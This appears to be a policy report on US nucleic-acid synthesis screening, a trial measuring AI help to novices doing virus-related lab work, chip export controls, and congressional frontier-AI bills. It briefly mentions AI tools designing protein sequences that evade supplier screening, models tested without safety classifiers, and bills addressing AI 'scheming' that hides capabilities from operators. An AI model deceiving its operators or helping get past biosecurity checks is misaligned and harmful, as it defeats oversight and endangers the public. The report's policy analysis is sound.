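The framework's purchasing rule for federally funded laboratories was to take effect in two stages. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. From October 13, 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for sets of short orders that a customer could join into something dangerous.

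The weak point was that suppliers would have had to vouch for themselves. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that suppliers could use any commercial, open-source or in-house software, and should apply NIST's standards where these were available. But according to Epstein and colleagues, when Biden left office NIST had not produced the specifications he had requested, and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced its stress tests.

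### Executive Order 14292 and the lapse

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt because that order had directed OSTP to write it. On May 5, nine days after the first duties were due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Much of the order concerned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework.

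Trump wanted a tougher rule than Biden's. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the order requires every federal life-science grant to make compliance a condition of payment, and violators can lose eligibility for up to five years. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. Such research makes up an estimated 25 percent of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

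The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the demand for enforceable screening and proposed that suppliers share data to help them spot fraudulent or malicious customers. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to write the funding rule into law. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warns that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

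OSTP missed its August 3, 2025, deadline for a new framework. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the old framework, but gave no date.

On June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, that more than 400 days had passed since the order and it was still "unclear if a revised or new framework has been developed" (Ossoff, 2026). He asked when the framework would be released and whether OSTP needed more authority from Congress. In July, the Congressional Research Service also could not determine whether a replacement existed, according to Legis1. A university purchasing office is unlikely to be able to follow a rule if a senator and Congress's own researchers cannot find out whether it is in force.

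Some suppliers still screened orders after the lapse. Five large suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common screening, and major companies commonly screened by 2024. Mehta and Hopkins describe smaller suppliers as inconsistent, and a purchasing rule would have put pressure on those companies.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The most useful account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, adds detail on how the government will approve suppliers.

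| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
| Proof of screening | Supplier's own attestation | NIST verifies the screening service; the health department lists approved suppliers |
| Minimum length checked | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
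| Benchtop machines that print DNA | Customer checks at sale; built-in screening recommended from October 2026 | Machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders; suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Consequences | Screening is a condition of funding | Liability for fraud, loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
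| Timing | From April 2025, with a second stage in October 2026 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

The biggest improvement is in verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both screening services and suppliers by trying to get past them. Researchers also face greater consequences, because compliance now affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole university.

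Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. His comments appeared in *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes that coverage in Chinese. Endy also worried about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and NIST's AI testing center is already short of money.

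On paper, this rule is stronger than Biden's, but its purchasing deadlines are later. Under the old schedule, funded laboratories would have had until October 2026 to start buying only from suppliers that screened sequences as short as 50 nucleotides. They now have about a year longer, and at the end of November 2026 the purchasing deadlines had not yet arrived.

The scope has barely changed, despite the aim of Trump's own order. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. One that also serves customers covered by the policy may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes.

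Esvelt also thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a loophole for people who work with shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The new requirements apply only to new machines, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. She adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it made from scratch.

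Technical change may be a bigger problem than any of these gaps. The day after the policy came out, staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, welcomed it as a big step but said they had needed to revise their own strategy within six months. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that, because of new assembly methods, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also think AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. Sentinel Bio has championed synthesis screening for years, so its statement that it might one day give the work lower priority deserves some weight.

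Screening also has gaps in the rest of the world. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 700 known suppliers. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission has proposed a law that would cover every supplier in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue.

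### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

Congress could close the domestic gap. On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would place the duty on sellers, regardless of who funds the research. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes, distributes or resells synthesis machines to them. This would include foreign companies with American customers but not American companies that sell DNA only abroad. NTI wants Congress to add sales to foreign customers.

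The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules. The main provisions are these:

- Suppliers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences and verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose.
- A shared system would help suppliers detect a customer who splits an order among several companies, without exposing confidential information. This resembles the data sharing that the AI Action Plan proposed.
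- Auditors would check suppliers' work, and testers would place adversarial orders at random intervals.
- A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its approved status.
- The attorney general could sue violators for up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company or other organization.

The department would have to update the rules at least every two years. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

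A $750,000 fine might not trouble a large company, but losing approved status would hurt more, because the bill would bar everyone who receives federal funds from buying from it. Either penalty would hurt small suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules can entrench large companies, which find compliance easier. They suggest expanding the market for outside screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own.

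Earlier bills had not become law. Members of Congress introduced two on gene synthesis in July 2023 and one on technical standards in 2024, which was reintroduced in April 2025. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed screening requirements. By August 2026 there was enough federal activity that *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devoted an appendix of about fifteen pages to proposals on biosecurity and AI.

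The bill's supporters include major American gene synthesis companies, which have endorsed rules for the whole US market because responsible suppliers now compete with others that don't pay for screening. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory screening would give domestic companies a competitive advantage, because suppliers that refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Cotton and Klobuchar begin their findings with the danger that America could lose its lead in biotechnology to foreign adversaries.

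Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a June 3, 2026 open letter titled *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among those who signed. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that a lack of knowledge would do meaningfully less to keep bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. They asked Congress to pass a single national standard during the current session. They also argued that keeping records matters as well as refusing orders, because people are less likely to misuse an order if they know investigators can trace it.

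Notably, the AI executives said in public that their industry's products may weaken a barrier to biological weapons. But the remedy they endorsed would require almost nothing of their companies. DNA suppliers would do the screening and pay the fines, and no AI developer would have to test or withhold a model. The letter is therefore good evidence of how seriously these companies take the danger, but weak evidence that they would accept rules on themselves.

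By mid-November neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, had become law. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. That timetable implies that the session in which the letter's signatories wanted a law will probably end without one.

### What a laboratory trial found

The best public experiment so far on how much AI helps someone make a virus supports a cautious conclusion. In summer 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous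 biology questions.

Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a relatively safe virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a long inventory.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

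Because so few people finished, the main result is very imprecise. It is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. To get a better estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

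The trial is more informative about why people failed. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. AI users' belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks.

These findings don't apply well to the models of December 2026, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025. A newer model that gave correct sequences would remove one of the main obstacles. It would not give a beginner manual skill or the habit of keeping cells free of contamination, so success may not rise as fast as test scores. Only repeating the experiment would show how much it would rise. The results also came out six months after the last session, which is a long time in AI, and a repeat would probably face the same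 delay. CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift could at least make such trials easier to compare.

The participants were novices working alone, so the trial also cannot show what AI adds for a trained biologist or a team. The organizers supplied the materials, so the experiment shows that skill was still a serious barrier for people who already had them, but it did not test whether AI could help someone get past a supplier's checks. Ossoff cites research on getting past those checks, in which AI tools designed new protein sequences that mimic known dangerous ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such tools could quickly make screening against a fixed list obsolete.

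### Bipartisan support and the missing eighteen months

Mehta and Hopkins attribute the survival of screening to a rare combination of bipartisan agreement that it was a matter of national security, industry support, and a series of incidents that kept it in view. The history supports them. A federal advisory board recommended tying research funds to the use of compliant suppliers in 2006. The White House began to review the old guidance in 2018, during Trump's first term, and the health department reopened the subject in August 2020. Trump's officials could therefore strengthen the rule in 2025 without adopting a Biden idea. The reporting duty for AI developers had no similar history, and it ended on the first day of Trump's second term.

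It is harder to say which part of the combination mattered most. Security hawks and DNA suppliers wanted roughly the same thing, so this case cannot show what would have happened if the suppliers had resisted, as much of Silicon Valley resisted SB 1047.

Despite broad support, no rule was in force between May 2025 and November 2026. Ordinary administrative weakness is a likely cause. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts stalled biosecurity work at the health department. The same order also required a companion policy on dangerous pathogen research within 120 days, but it did not appear until July 28, 2026 (UCLA 2026), almost eleven months late. The president clearly cared about that subject, so the delay in screening probably did not reflect special reluctance about AI risks.

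The delay still fits poorly with the relabeling account, which predicts that officials kept doing the same work under more acceptable names. Here the name hardly changed, from a "framework" for nucleic acid synthesis screening to a "national policy" for it. But for a year and a half laboratories had no binding rule to follow, although the administration plainly wanted screening throughout. Officials did change the justification. Biden's White House had presented screening as a way to manage AI, and Trump moved it into an order about biological research. He kept the word "safety" in that order's title, a month before Lutnick removed it from the AI institute's name.

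Trump ordered stricter screening eleven months before Anthropic finished Mythos, so the idea that safety policy revived after that model does not fit much better. The executives' letter and Ossoff's questions may have made OSTP act faster in 2026, but no public evidence shows that they did.

NIST now has until October 2027 to get the system working. If it has not verified enough screening services by then, funded laboratories will struggle to find an approved supplier, and officials will face pressure to postpone the rule again.

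## Chip export controls as a safety measure

Competition with China gives the US government reasons both to keep and to loosen the chip controls that the Trump administration inherited. Withholding the hardware could help the US beat China, but each sale earns money for an American company and may keep a customer from switching to a Chinese supplier. Since 2025, the US government has acted on both reasons, sometimes within the same year.

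### How officials measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, decides which chips need a license mainly by their speed. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, as they do in manufacturers' advertising. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. In practice, anyone can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

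In October 2023, BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a company could sell small, fast chips that each fell under the limit and let the buyer combine them. A data-center chip bound for China has since faced controls if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
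- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The table applies this test to two Nvidia chips.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | More than three times the main limit | Below every limit |

The H20 falls short of the second condition by 32 points of TPP and the third by 0.3 of density. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the 2023 rule and deliberately kept it below these thresholds.

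TPP does not measure memory, though, and the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100. That speed matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, so a chip that is poor for training by the official measure can still be very useful to an AI company.

### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022. It restricted chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, one of these versions. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test and stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia then produced the H20.

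A week before Biden left office, officials went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and kept China cut off. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, one exception would have let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

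Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule (Faegre Drinker, 2025). After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the next year and a half as a period of uncertainty about which parts still applied.

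### The safety provisions lost with it

Most of the Diffusion Rule concerned who could buy chips. The clearest exception was a new control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied it to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Biden's reporting duty. Developers would often have needed a license to send such weights abroad. The rule also set security conditions for data centers with standing authorization to import chips in bulk, including protections against intruders and dishonest staff.

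These provisions dealt with the theft and spread of dangerous models, whoever had built them. However, a license requirement doesn't stop theft, and the rule left out open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Still, the control on weights would have given the government a published legal standard for where the most capable private models could go, and nothing has replaced it. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026, and in November it formally deleted the control on weights.

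### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, this time with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20, which his officials had stopped in April. A rule issued the next month made chips with a TPP below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review if their memory bandwidth was also below a set limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips, with a TPP of around 36,000, remained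 ineligible.

The conditions published in the Federal Register mostly protect American buyers. For each product, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and the exports may not take factory capacity away from American orders. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. None of these conditions depends on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities.

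The opening did little for Nvidia. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 the company had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

### Remote access through overseas data centers

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in Malaysia. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026).

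The rule requires a license to ship advanced chips when the seller knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It does not treat renting out that computing power as an export. This avoids the legal problem that weakened the directive against Anthropic, because shipping a chip is plainly an export.

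"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in one data center or across several linked ones. A cluster of that size has a theoretical maximum of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, it would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company that stayed under the limit could run or adapt a good model but could not train a frontier model from scratch in any useful time.

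BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the remote-access rule because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat.

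The controls are harder to apply to existing arrangements. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about whether past arrangements were legal contestable. It is too early to know whether the operators will comply.

### The chip bills and the defense bill

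Congress has mostly tried to make the controls harder for a president to loosen. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and lawmakers dropped it from the annual defense bill. Part of the idea survived in the H200 conditions. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill.

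The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over cloud access itself. The House passed it in January 2026. By December lawmakers were pursuing similar aims through one of three bills they hoped to attach to the new defense bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.
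- The Chip Security Act would require some means of checking whether exported chips are still where they should be.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

According to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, lawmakers moved in July to add three China-focused measures to the defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains. Domestic opponents wanted them left out of the bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

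On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed, and that the negotiators expected to release the text within days. The measures were not yet law on December 4, but they had a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

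### Smuggling and enforcement

At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

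Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working. The cases that reach court are smaller. On the same day that Trump announced the government would license H200 sales, the Justice Department described its prosecution of a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

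The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how slow enforcement can be. US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). That June, US officials and Singaporean police inspected the company in person (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In November 2026, US officials were still promising to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred". Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

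*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) provides further evidence, reporting on purchases by universities that the United States had specifically tried to cut off.

The Chip Security Act is meant to address this problem, but its text leaves a lot to the Commerce Department, which could choose location checks by electronic signal, on-site audits or some other method, and would have up to a year to impose it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which could be announced in advance. Nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice because operators who know the date can move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this is a good point that doesn't depend on it.

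In late November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require companies abroad that rent out AI computing to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese developers do seem to be held back by the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

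The gap in abilities is harder to interpret. The US testing center's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind suggests a real lag, but the British institute found the gap in hacking ability narrowing. If the controls were becoming more effective, the gap should probably have grown. But Chinese developers might have caught up entirely if there had been no controls, and they also had smuggled chips, rented chips and the H20. The controls have never gone long without a large loophole, so their record is little evidence of what controls without one would do.

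A chip shortage also limits how many people can use a model. A developer that trains a dangerous system on scarce hardware may still struggle to run thousands of copies. This benefit disappears once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone with chips elsewhere can then run the model.

### Whether the controls are safety policy

The best safety argument for chip export controls is that they affect developers whom Washington cannot otherwise influence. No American agency can require Moonshot to test a model like Kimi K3 before publishing it, so restricting hardware is one of the few options left. Export controls also apply before training starts, whereas the 2026 review framework covers American models that are almost ready for release.

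Supporters also argue that a lead over China gives the US time to be cautious. A 30-day government review could fit within an eight-month lead, using up about an eighth of it. But the time helps only if someone uses it for safety, and Trump shortened that review after worrying about America's lead. If officials are unwilling to give up any of the lead, the controls will widen the gap between the two countries without making the race safer.

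Using the controls as leverage has a similar problem. The United States could offer China chips in exchange for commitments on testing or on the release of dangerous models, but when Trump relaxed the controls, he asked for a share of the revenue instead. The AI Overwatch Act would make further concessions harder to offer, which pleases those who distrust his bargaining but weakens the controls as leverage.

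Critics can point to the government's own explanations. BIS says the November rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and in the same announcement it promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology". The Senate hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). More importantly, the rules sort companies by where they are based, so a careful developer in Hangzhou cannot get the chips while a reckless one in Texas can buy as many as it can afford. That makes sense as a way to limit a military rival, but it does nothing about an American model that escapes its developer's control.

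The controls could increase the danger by encouraging China to build its own chip industry and to see talk of AI safety as a cover for containment. Beijing's complaints are consistent with this, though Beijing would probably complain about any effective control. If Chinese factories caught up, the United States would lose its influence over the hardware and might have gained only a few years.

The case for verification depends less on who is ahead. Any future agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would need a way to check compliance, and large collections of chips are easier to find than software. The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software could supply part of that system by showing where chips are, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing. They would need access to American data centers too, and both the bill and Nvidia's requirement apply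 only to chips abroad.

On balance, the controls are security policy with some real safety benefits, mostly against misuse of Chinese models. They survived the change of government because a president can defend them without mentioning safety. The part that disappeared was the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which was harder to justify as a way of beating China because it would have put new duties on American developers.

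## National-security bills on frontier AI in Congress

Lawmakers have tried to pass chip controls through the annual defense bill, and the few provisions on highly advanced AI that Congress has agreed on since 2024 became law through it. None of the stand-alone bills on extreme AI risk has become law.

Lawmakers were presenting extreme AI risks as a matter of national security before Trump returned to office, so the political turn of 2025 did not create that framing in Congress. In December 2024 the sponsors of the most forceful bill said it dealt "exclusively with safeguarding U.S. national security against extreme risks", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

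### Four bills compared

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to retire, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Nine months later, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would write CAISI, the government's testing center, into law. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the AI Cyber Defense Act, which deals with distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

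| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Future of AI Innovation Act, 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Republicans, two Democrats, one independent | One Republican, one Democrat | Two Republicans, two Democrats | One Republican, one Democrat |
| Harm named | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control, deception by AI, hostile use, threats to infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and jobs | Cyberattacks on AI systems; CBRN and energy-security threats | Copying of American models by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
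| Agency | New AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | CAISI, within NIST | NIST |
| Developer's duty | Test models, report results, meet security standards | Join a testing program; hand over code, data and weights on request | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if safeguards are insufficient | Only if the developer does not take part | None | None |
| Fate | Lapsed when that Congress ended | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee | Announced in October 2026 |

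### The power to prohibit a release

Romney's bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement, if people in the United States could use them. This would have included Chinese models. The bill would also have treated publishing a model openly as deploying it.

A developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the new office and submit the results. The evaluation would have measured uplift by comparing the model's dangerous outputs with what a person could do without such a model. Officials could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, as in the draft order that Trump rejected. If they found that the developer had not done enough about CBRN or cyber risks, they could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

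The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the Commerce Department acted against its models in June 2026. However, the text did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, and left timing to later regulations.

The office could not have required tests for any other kind of risk. Loss of control might have come up only in a study of "unforeseen challenges" every two years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still called the bill the first comprehensive legislation he had seen on "the existential risks posed by AI", in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. His description fits the bill's treatment of engineered pandemics much better than its treatment of models that escape their developers.

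The bill's sponsors put "dominance" in its title and "safety" in the name of the office, so they evidently thought the two terms were compatible. They introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Its failure is poor evidence about whether the approach could have passed, because there was so little time for a vote.

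### Loss of control in a Republican bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives the most weight to loss of control. Hawley, a Republican, is the lead sponsor, and the bill was introduced in the first year of Trump's second term. FedScoop contrasted it with the president's move away from Biden's safety-centered approach. The senators name "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. They also name job losses and civil liberties, which most security bills do not address.

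The program's definition of loss of control is so broad that ordinary software faults could qualify. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. This matters less than it would in a law that punished each incident, because the program is meant to collect data on how likely such incidents are.

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing program, and one that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks on the model's safeguards at least as sophisticated as those expected from real criminals. But a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did badly on every test.

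The bill's larger effect would come later, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Its options for managing superintelligence could include "potential nationalization". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers would have to hand over information or pay, and says it is certain to grow into active regulation. That seems too strong, since Congress would have to pass another law to adopt the recommendations. The bill also provides no new money. It was still only a proposal in February 2026, when AGORA collected its text (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

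### Bills for the testing center, and against copying

The Senate's bill on the testing center predates the center's renaming as CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version on July 31, 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), and MeriTalk reports a voice vote. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2026, their press release, as reproduced by Capitol Releases, said the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* presents it as a way to keep American leadership in a global race.

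The 2026 text gives the center seventeen functions, including examining safeguards against the use of AI for CBRN threats and listing occupations that need AI training. The center would gain no enforcement power.

The confidentiality clause could do some harm. Anything a company considers confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the center could see it. Other agencies could get aggregated information with identifying details removed. Read literally, the clause would stop the center from showing a developer's confidential files to the NSA, although experts from other agencies now take part in the center's testing.

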